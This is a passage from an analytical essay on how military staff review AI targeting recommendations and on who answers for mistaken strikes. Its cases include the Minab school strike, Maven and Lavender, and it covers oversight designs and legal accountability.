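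Oversight also raised trust. Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, but average trust was almost the same under international and American regulation (0.67 and 0.66), so the officers may mainly have wanted some outside check. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it is a big part of the future.

The survey recorded what officers said about hypothetical systems, without the pressure of fatigue or a queue of targets. Because it described battlefield technology on ground, air or space platforms, its results are only indirect evidence about advice in a headquarters, although Lushenko applies them to strategic decisions.

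Lushenko (2023) reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can support using AI systems they don't trust. They may think that an imperfect system is better than none, or that the decision is not theirs to make. An officer's approval is therefore poor evidence that the officer found the advice convincing, and a commander who wants to know about doubts has to ask about them separately.

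### How AI could strengthen experts

One argument for giving experts AI is that it saves them time. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds, Defense One reports. A civilian harm specialist who no longer has to assemble population data by hand could spend the day on the 20 most doubtful targets. One defense official told The Intercept that a new Maven tool, which gives field commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment, provides a "better layer of protection".

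AI could also recover knowledge that an organization has lost track of. A search across all intelligence tools might have found the analyst's 2019 remark about the school in Minab. Software might catch experts' errors, such as the wrong label that stayed on that building through several human reviews.

War on the Rocks goes further and proposes using AI as a permanent red team, which would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria and point out precedents and allies' sensitivities. A machine would not tire of objecting or worry about promotion. In the ceasefire example, though, it could warn about the talks only if somebody had entered them into a system it could read, which is very unlikely for secret talks, whereas the policy adviser might know about them from a conversation.

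So far the public evidence for these benefits is mostly about speed. A better test would be to plant 50 known errors among 1,000 practice targets and give the targets to experts alone, to software alone and to experts with software. If the experts and the software each caught 30 errors alone but caught 40 together, each would be catching errors the other missed. If together they caught only the 30 that the software caught alone, the experts would probably be deferring to it.

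Headquarters could also record whether specialists spend the time they save on checking targets or on producing more of them. They could test the same analysts without software every year to detect any loss of skill before a war. For the Army's civilian assessment assistant, the most useful addition to the 97 percent figure would be a count of the schools and clinics that the faster assessments missed.

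## Rules and designs for effective human review

An American headquarters could already plant known errors in its exercises, but no published rule requires it to. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not apply to software that only gives advice.

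### What American rules require

The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, as the Arms Control Association points out, and it does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon can field a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before fielding. Some defensive weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, don't need these approvals. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, the phrase has been a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

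The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets "that have been selected by an operator". If Maven ranks a truck first among its targets, an officer clicks "accept", and a homing missile hits the truck, then under this definition the officer selected the target. The directive requires the missile, but not the software that ranked the truck, to pass its tests.

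Some of the directive's rules for weapons would suit decision support well. It requires data sources that can be audited and an interface that trained operators can easily understand. It also requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or environment change substantially. A similar rule for decision support could have required a review when Maven's language models changed in 2026.

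In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in September, and no public sign of a new version had appeared by December 5. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the update to cover decision support. They would require operators to review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, and lawyers to review the software itself, as lawyers do with new weapons.

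Pentagon leaders have mostly pushed for speed. The department announced in a January memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office later surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The guidelines are a memo, which has less force than a department instruction.

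The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. The new doctrine anticipates a move from having a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true of current practice even if the move described in the doctrine happens later.

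Congress has started to regulate the models. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Lawfare reports that the assessment framework must include testing procedures and "compliance with ethical principles". This could lead to better figures on Maven's accuracy, but even when a model is accurate, reviewers may still click "accept" without checking its output.

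The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act addresses the problem more directly by making the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version emphasizes human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress still seemed to be negotiating the bill in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

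The Pentagon's rule for AI-written code, which took effect on September 8, 2026, is much more exact. Developers must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. No published rule appears to set the same requirements for targets that AI proposes.

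### Allied and international rules

Allied policies are about as open to interpretation as American policy. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a British directive from 2024, covers military AI more broadly, so it also applies to decision support. NATO members agreed in 2021 to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems but exempts military ones.

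Two international texts address the reviewer's behavior more directly. Kahn notes that both the draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy mention automation bias. The declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general and calls for training to reduce the bias. Neither text binds any government or sets a level of performance, such as the share of planted errors a reviewer should catch, so a government could satisfy both with a short training course.

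### Can design replace the last-minute check?

Phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" do not specify when a person should exercise that judgment. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that human judgment is least reliable in the last moment before a strike, especially when the stakes are highest.

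Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van may be carrying explosives or groceries. An operator would consider its route, its timing and whether it moves like other traffic. Santoro argues that designers can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person, and that if they aren't, an exhausted operator's intuition is a poor basis for killing anyone. Critics say that combat is too varied for a model to learn, but Santoro replies that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data is probably too new for a stressed person as well.

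Any way of deciding will miss some threats or hit some harmless vans. Santoro wants leaders to set that balance in advance, so that it doesn't vary from one operator to the next. With *H* again standing for the harm of hitting a wrong target and *V* for the value of hitting a right one, a strike is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the van is hostile satisfies:

p > H ÷ (H + V)

If a wrong strike on an empty road does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the probability that the strike is right should be at least about 67 percent. The threshold rises to about 95 percent if the ratio is 20 to 1, as it might be beside a market. Few operators could apply such values consistently under fire, and Santoro is right that a family's safety should not depend on which operator is on shift.

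The first objection is that designers can set *H* for roads and markets, but not for circumstances they failed to foresee. The second is that a threshold addresses whether the van is hostile, not whether attacking it is wise. In the earlier example of the enemy commander in secret ceasefire talks, the strike could be a mistake even if the identification were 99 percent certain.

Design can partly meet these objections. A rule that no one may strike a senior commander without consulting the policy adviser would send that case to someone who might know about the talks. The designers could write this rule without foreseeing the talks, as long as they knew that senior commanders sometimes matter for political reasons. But the rule works by bringing in a person with authority to stop the strike, so it still relies on human judgment late in the process.

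Santoro's case against override is also limited to operators under extreme time pressure who have "no more information than the system itself possesses". Such operators can add little, just as a reviewer who reads the same database as the software catches few of its errors. But an operator who can call a patrol with a view of the van has more information than the system.

Santoro would have operators monitor the system for unusual patterns instead of second-guessing individual strikes. If a system's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent while a force struck 340 targets a day, the average pace in Iran, wrong strikes would rise from 17 to 34 a day. A monitor who learned every result immediately would notice within a day or so, but if results took three weeks to arrive, the fault would cause about 360 extra wrong strikes before the monitor could detect it. A single mistaken strike on a school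 among 1,000 targets would not show up in the pattern.

Some experimental evidence supports Santoro's doubts. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and raised it when the people were better. This is a warning for any force that expects a person to improve on a very accurate system, although overall accuracy isn't the only aim.

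Minab is a difficult case for Santoro's argument because commanders reportedly bypassed a built-in safeguard, the Pentagon's alerts for old records. Such safeguards do not help if people can switch them off when they are in a hurry. The argument is most convincing when the target is a van that will be gone in a minute, and much weaker when it is a building.

### Which designs have evidence

A better review process has to suit its reviewers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) uses a list of four requirements that resembles information, time, skill and authority but includes motivation. In the study's workshops, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had better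 experiences when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases.

A targeting cell could divide its attention in the same way, but some dangerous cases would not look borderline, such as an old database entry that clearly labels a school as a naval facility.

The participants then sketched better interfaces on paper. The sketches show what reviewers want, but not what would help them catch more errors. There is even less evidence on designs for military targeting. In this table, "none known" means there seems to be no public account of a force using the design for targeting, though some forces may use it in secret.

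| Design | Evidence | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment before the machine's | Tested on civilians | None known |
| Check against an independent source | No public trial in targeting | US missile warning; Israel, which later relaxed its rule |
| Display of rejected options | Proposed | None known |
| Display of data age | No public trial | US alerts for old records |
| Second AI that argues against a target | Proposed | Palantir's new function in Maven is a partial version |
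| Block on stale data | Proposed | US had a version that commanders could bypass |
| Limits on pace | Proposed | None known |
| Operator certification | Indirect | US certifies people for related tasks |
| Logs for later audit | Proposed for targeting | US requires records for AI-written code |

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst could record what an image shows before seeing the software's label. Wilson and colleagues treat this order as a design choice. In 2024 the psychologist Ujué Agudo and colleagues published two experiments in which civilians judged fictional defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. This is consistent with the West Point aircraft task, where everyone answered before seeing the advice and the rate of following wrong advice was low.

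This design gives up some of the time that the software saved, because someone has to examine each target properly. It also can't hide everything, because analysts who see only images in which the software found a launcher will soon learn to find one in each. To counter this, a headquarters could mix in images that the software had rejected. If these made up one image in five, a force striking 340 targets a day would need 85 extra images. At five minutes each, the first look at all 425 would take about 35 hours, or the work of four or five people on eight-hour shifts.

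That seems manageable, and it would also keep analysts practicing the task unaided, which should slow any loss of skill. Their commander would also learn how often people and software disagree. If an analyst's first answer always matched the final one, the headquarters could check whether the analyst was good at the task or had found a way to see the software's label early.

### Checking an independent source

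A second source helps only if it could have contradicted the first. The Israeli military originally had a rule for confirming Lavender's predictions with human sources, which provided this kind of check, but commanders later relaxed it. Two reports may also come from the same informant, and a system that counted them as separate confirmations would make the officer more confident without adding any information.

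Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public maps, such as Google Maps, and flag anything odd for a person to review. This inexpensive check might well have flagged the school in Minab. But maps omit many clinics and shelters, especially in a war, so the absence of a conflict with the map is weak evidence that a target is safe to strike. An enemy could also label an ammunition depot as a school, so a conflict should prompt a reviewer to examine a recent photograph more closely but should not cancel the strike automatically.

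The main difficulty is collecting the second source. Satellites and drones are also needed for other missions, and a headquarters with thousands of old files cannot photograph every site at once. It would have to start with the targets where a mistake would kill the most people.

### Showing rejected options and the age of the data

In the earlier example of twelve plans, a line under the shortlist could have alerted the commander to the best one: "Nine plans not shown. One has an expected death toll of 1 and expected damage of 84 percent." The commander could then have opened it.

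Showing all the rejected plans would not work when a tool produces 300 solutions to one problem. The designer has to choose a second criterion, such as civilian deaths, and that choice can also hide a good plan. Still, seeing the leading plan under each of two criteria at least lets commanders tell that the ranking depends on the criterion, which they couldn't learn from three plans that all scored well on the same one.

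Showing the age of the data is simpler, but the software has to show the date of the newest evidence for a label, such as the last image in which somebody identified a naval facility, rather than the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab record several times without correcting it. A screen that read "last reviewed 2024" would have made the label look current even if the evidence for it was from 2013.

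Showing a date next to the label adds almost no work, which also makes the date easy to ignore. If 400 of 1,000 targets have old dates, officers may soon stop noticing the dates.

### A second AI that argues against the target

A second model could search for reasons not to strike, such as playground markings, a canceled phone number or a recent change of tenant. The AI red team proposed in War on the Rocks would do something similar, and Palantir's new function does some of this. In its new doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms.

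The usefulness of such a critic depends heavily on its false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the critic objects to 80 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. It raises 206 objections, of which only eight are justified:

8 ÷ (8 + 198) ≈ 4 percent

Reviewing the critic's 206 objections at half an hour each would take 103 hours, and an officer who found 24 of every 25 mistaken would probably start dismissing them. If the critic objected to only 2 percent of the correct targets, it would raise about 28 objections, and the officer would be much less likely to miss the eight justified ones.

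The critic must also have different information from the first model, or it may produce a fluent argument about blast radius but fail to detect a wrong label. A model from another company would help only with errors that come from the first model itself.

### Blocking approval when data are stale

Instead of only displaying a warning, the software could refuse to send a target forward until someone adds recent evidence. The reason for such a block is that small yearly changes add up. Suppose that 2 percent of buildings on a target list change their use each year. The chance that a ten-year-old label is wrong is then:

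1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

For a one-year-old label, the chance is 2 percent. This rate is invented. Runways change use less often than houses, so a sensible block would have different time limits for different kinds of target.

Commanders will sometimes need to waive the block on targets with outdated files, for example if a missile battery is about to fire from one of those sites. To keep waivers rare, the software could require a written reason for each one and let an officer waive the block for only one target at a time. Approving 400 such targets would then take 400 decisions, which would be slow enough that officers might prefer to check the files.

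The drawback of such a block is that some genuine targets would survive the first night of a war. Staff might also get past the block by attaching any recent photograph without studying it, in which case they could still miss the soccer pitch.

### Limits on pace

Annett and Giordano argue that the friction in older command systems forced people to pause and reflect, and that AI is removing it. They propose restoring some of it through mandatory human checkpoints where the risk of escalation passes a set level. Humans would be more deeply involved in high-risk operations, while urgent ones could run with more autonomy. They give no test results for this proposal.

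A simpler limit would set a minimum review time and cap the day's targets at the number the available teams can review. A commander who wanted more targets would have to find extra teams or openly reduce the review time. Superiors could question either decision, whereas at present review time can shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

A delay on the "accept" button would do little on its own. Officers might spend the time reading email, and unlimited time did little to stop the Wharton participants from following a faulty chatbot. The delay has to come with a useful task, such as opening the image or calling the nearby unit.

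Pace limits also carry a military risk. An enemy without such limits could strike first, and a fixed quota might run out just as rocket launchers appeared. Exempting enemy weapons that are firing or about to fire would remove most of this risk. Commanders would then have an incentive to classify more targets as urgent, so someone would have to check how often they used the exemption.

### Certifying operators

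Kahn argues that armed forces may be better placed than companies to govern AI because they control who uses a system and how those people train. The US military already certifies the staff who measure target coordinates and estimate collateral damage. Trump's June memorandum ordered a training curriculum on AI for national security staff within 120 days. To be certified, staff should have to show that they can catch a model's failures, in addition to taking a course on how models fail.

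Suppose an exam contains 20 wrong targets among many right ones, and candidates must catch at least 14 of the wrong ones to pass. Someone who catches 80 percent of wrong targets on average would pass about 91 percent of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 6 percent of the time. The examiners would also need to limit how many right targets a candidate could reject, because otherwise a candidate could get a perfect score by rejecting every target.

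An exam with a realistic error rate would be very long. If 5 percent of real recommendations are wrong, an exam with 20 errors needs 400 targets, which would take 200 hours at half an hour each. If a third of the exam's recommendations were wrong, it would need only 60 targets and 30 hours. But people are more alert when errors are common, so candidates might do better in the exam than at work.

Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images their screeners see. A targeting cell could similarly plant false nominations in its ordinary work. This would be quite safe in peacetime exercises, but in a war, staff would have to remove every fake before it reached a pilot, and a single failure could cause the kind of strike the test is supposed to prevent.

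Certificates would also need to expire when the software changes, because its typical mistakes may change. Only the Maven users who vet, validate or approve targets would need to retake the exam.

### Logs for later audit

A useful log would record what the officer saw, which options the software left out, the model version, who waived a warning, and whether anyone opened the underlying image. Annett and Giordano want decision logs that others can audit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the model's written reasoning in readable form. That record could help investigators, but a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer, so the log should keep the source data as well.

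Logs wouldn't stop the first bad strike, but they could help prevent later ones. They would also show whether AI had assisted a particular strike. The risk is that reviewers will act only to satisfy the log. If superiors check whether officers opened the image, officers will open it and close it again without studying it.

Auditors could guard against this by re-examining a random sample of approved targets in depth before the strikes. If 5 percent of a list of 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 60 will very probably contain at least one error:

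1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

At two hours per target, the audit would take 120 hours, or a day for five teams working around the clock. Finding a wrong target would be a reason to examine more of the list, but an audit that found no errors would not justify dropping the individual checks. The Israeli military reportedly used its sample of Lavender's results to justify dropping them.

Reading the logs and running the audits also requires staff. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the department's guidelines, received authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the remaining posts, KJZZ reports.

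## Who should answer for the decision

A good log can show which officer waived a warning, but a superior, a court or a legislature still has to act on it. Accountability for a wrongful strike comes in four kinds:

- **Criminal:** a court punishes a person for a crime.
- **Disciplinary:** an organization punishes its own members, for example with a reprimand, a dismissal or a court-martial for neglect of duty.
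- **State:** a country answers to other countries for breaking international law and owes reparation.
- **Political:** legislators and voters withhold money or office.

One kind of responsibility often applies without the others. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021. Crootof notes that the government called the Kunduz attack a "tragic incident" and the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake".

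### The duty to check a target

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This rule appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined. But Gabor Rona, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, writes in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that the US does not dispute that the rule is also customary law, which binds every state. Rona concludes that the attack on the school in Minab almost certainly broke the rule.

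What is feasible depends on time, resources and danger. A crew with two minutes to stop a rocket launcher can do very little. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) argues that the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with the standard, because the target was a fixed building, the data were years old, and unclassified satellite images showed a school. The duty also continues after the first missile. If planners could have learned what it hit before the next one arrived, they had to take that into account. If they had programmed every missile in advance, whoever chose that plan has to justify it.

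Better software may make the duty to take precautions stricter. A headquarters that can compare 1,000 targets with current maps in an hour can't easily argue that doing so was not feasible. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) adds that planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and can set it to flag old ones. If they fed it outdated data at Minab, that would itself be a failure to take precautions.

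However, a breach of the laws of war is not always a war crime. Rona, who helped to draft a document defining the International Criminal Court's crimes, gives the example of a rule that prisoners of war may have musical instruments, which no criminal statute seems to enforce. The countries that drafted the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, deliberately left out the failure to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague to justify punishment. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia linked precautions to the crime of attacking civilians, but it had no separate offense of failing to take them.

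### Why an honest mistake is seldom a crime

Most war crimes have a mental element, which is what the accused must have intended or known. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". An officer who sincerely believes a school is a naval base does not intend to attack a school, even if a minute's checking would have shown otherwise.

Software strengthens this defense. If a target had an official classification, had passed through Maven and had a colleague's endorsement, the officer had good reasons to believe it was military. A convincing system therefore makes it harder to punish errors as well as to notice them.

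Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk, is enough for a war crime. Just Security holds that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counts reckless violations as war crimes too. The Asser Institute, a Dutch research center for international law, argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk at Minab. That seems too strong on the public evidence, because an officer with a thousand files may never have looked at that one building, even though anyone who did would easily see it was a school.

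The risk also depends on how many targets a person is responsible for. Suppose that 400 targets have alerts for old records, and that each has a 2 percent chance of having become a civilian building. An officer who approves one of them takes a 2 percent risk of hitting civilians. A commander who waives all 400 alerts should expect about eight such errors, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97 percent

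The commander could foresee the harm much better than the officer could. But courts normally judge each attack separately, and it isn't clear that they would add up the risks across attacks.

Command responsibility, a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates, does not easily fill the gap. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security applies a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors. Even the "should have known" standard applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so a commander is not liable under this doctrine if every subordinate made an honest mistake.

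Rona sees a better chance of prosecution under American law. The US War Crimes Act incorporates an article of a 1907 treaty that requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The article doesn't mention schools, but Rona argues that it covers them, so failing to take precautions would be a crime. This reading is untested, and Just Security points out that the act exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks. The Justice Department first used the act in December 2023, against four soldiers on the Russian side of the war in Ukraine.

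Rona adds that the act sets no time limit for war crimes that cause death, so a future administration could prosecute. But a president can pardon federal crimes before anyone is charged. Other countries could also prosecute Americans who travel there, if their laws allow it. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

Military law offers a more realistic charge. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, even when it results from carelessness. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. Just Security considers this the most suitable route for Minab if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a particular person. Article 92 applies only to service members, so it would not cover civilian officials or Palantir's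 engineers.

### What the UN mission found

On September 17, 2026, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the strike on the school was a war crime. It classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that is not properly directed at a military target. The mission found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

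The mission applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would, and it described a country's awareness, not a person's. The relevant knowledge can be spread across an organization without any one member having all of it. At Minab, one analyst had reportedly noted the changes to the building in 2019, and other people bypassed the alerts years later. Together they may have known enough to make the strike reckless, but a criminal court would need to find that one person knew enough.

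The mission's account of the facts also differs from the one US officials gave reporters. The mission held that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but they involve different people: whoever kept the database with the old label, and whoever collected and assessed the tip about the commander.

The finding is not legally binding, though courts could use the evidence later. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Some critics share the mission's concerns. Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

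The United States can be responsible as a state even if no American committed a crime, because failing to take feasible precautions breaches international law. Human Rights Watch states that a government responsible for such a breach owes full reparation, including compensation. This is hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, can generally take a case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

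### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with learning machines, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In outline, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and roughly foresee its behavior.
2. A learning machine develops its own rules from experience, so in some cases neither its makers nor its users can control or foresee what it does.
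3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, in those cases, nobody is responsible.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons, adding the premise that fighting a war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. Sparrow argued that the programmers can't answer for them if they warned the buyer that the weapon might make its own choices, and that the commander can't if those choices did not follow from the orders. The machine can't either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

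A weaker version of this argument still applies to a decision support system, even though no strike happens until an officer approves it. The first premise requires both control and knowledge, and neither the officer nor the engineers have both. The officer controls the order but doesn't know how the model tends to fail, while the engineers know more about the model but have no say over the order.

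The usual reply is that people chose to deploy the system. They can measure how often it is wrong, even if they may be unable to foresee which recommendations will be. The Israeli military reportedly found that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and still dropped the individual checks. Nobody could predict which names were wrong, but commanders could predict thousands of errors on a list of 37,000, and they can answer for accepting them. Using the system without measuring its error rate would also have been a choice.

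This reply is convincing for most known failures, including those at Minab, where people made or allowed each reported mistake. It is less convincing in two situations. First, a force might test a system thoroughly and still be fooled by a deception that no reasonable tester would have thought of, which is closer to an accident than to wrongdoing. Second, criminal law was built to punish acts like choosing to kill a particular family, and choosing a system with a 10 percent error rate is a different kind of act.

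A more ordinary problem is that many people share the work. Suppose five people can each check a target, and each check has an independent 50 percent chance of catching an error. If all five check, they catch the error 97 percent of the time. If one person skips the check, the other four still catch the error 94 percent of the time, so skipping seems almost harmless. But if all five skip it for that reason, no one catches the error. Rona calls this diffusion of responsibility a risk in its own right, because people who are hard to hold accountable have less reason to avoid mistakes. Software can add to the risk by giving all five people another check to rely on.

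### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

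The pattern appears in a civilian case from March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a phone, so there was some basis for the blame. But Uber had also assigned one person to monitor a machine that rarely needed intervention, a dull job that people do badly.

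An officer who approves hundreds of AI-generated targets is in a similar position, and military discipline makes that officer easy to blame. A captain who approves a file without opening it may have broken a specific duty, and a court-martial can try that offense. Courts-martial have no jurisdiction over a defense secretary who cuts staff who work on civilian harm, because the secretary is a civilian exercising political authority.

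Criminal law could instead shift blame to policymakers. Rona argues that they may be easier to prosecute than the people who carried out the attack, who would be liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful. Prosecutors might, for example, try to link Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's criticism of "stupid rules of engagement" to changes in the rules that led to the strike. But such a prosecution is years away, if it ever happens, while a commander can reprimand a captain within days.

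The Pentagon has not publicly blamed any individual for Minab. Any blame should depend on whether that person could have obtained a recent image, taken the time to study it and stopped the strike.

### Who controlled what at Minab

The table applies that test to five candidates. It relies on the reported failures, many of which come from anonymous officials.

| Candidate | What they controlled | What they could know | Who can call them to account |
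|---|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Whether this target went forward | The label and whatever else was in the file | Superiors, court-martial |
| Commander | Vetting, alerts, use of specialists | That many records were old | Superiors, court-martial, Congress |
| Leaders who set the pace | Timing, scale, staffing | That less time and fewer staff meant fewer checks | Congress, voters, possibly a future prosecutor |
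| Owner of the database | Corrections and links to other tools | That the system had long-standing faults | Pentagon leaders, Congress, auditors |
| Supplier | Displays, warnings, built-in checks | How the software fails and what users expect of it | Mainly the Pentagon as its customer |

The commander had the strongest combination of control and knowledge. The commander could have ordered vetting, consulted the civilian harm specialist or held back flagged targets, and did not need to know about the school to see that some labels would be wrong. The approving officer's responsibility depends on details the Pentagon has not published, above all whether the alert was still visible when the file arrived.

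Political leaders could not be expected to know about one building, but they controlled how many buildings the military would attack on the first day, and nobody below them could easily refuse. If they demanded 1,000 targets after being told that only 600 were ready, they should answer for the other 400. If commanders assured them that all 1,000 were ready, the commanders bear more of the responsibility. The public record doesn't show which happened.

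The managers of the database would probably attract the least attention, though they may have had the easiest chance to prevent the error. There is an unusual precedent for sanctioning the people who handled the data. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff used an outdated map and databases that lacked the embassy's new address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims.

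Congress can call the leaders to account, but so far it has mostly asked questions. On July 13, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to release, within a week, an unclassified version of its findings on the Iran school strike. They also requested a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on.

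Unlike a letter, control over money can compel someone to act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defense authorization act would limit Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases its findings on Minab and on two strikes in Yemen, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). This puts pressure on Hegseth, who has the power to publish the report.

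### What suppliers owe

Palantir has said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it. Most supplier contracts divide responsibility this way, since a company that sells a database program does not usually vouch for what customers enter. But Palantir knew more than its customers about what Maven would and wouldn't flag. If it also knew that staff expected the software to catch stale intelligence, it should have corrected them, though there is no public evidence that it knew. Palantir added a check after the strike, which shows that one was technically possible, but not that the company had a duty to supply it earlier.

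American courts give victims little chance to test such questions. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, because US law bars suits over the military's combat activities.

Suppliers have another defense even outside combat. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. The court reasoned that the government should be free to trade safety against military performance, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits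 on to the government.

The warning condition would suit decision support well, because it ties the supplier's protection to sharing what it knows. The specifications condition fits less well. No document sets out precisely how a learned model distinguishes a truck from a launcher, so it is unclear what the government would be approving.

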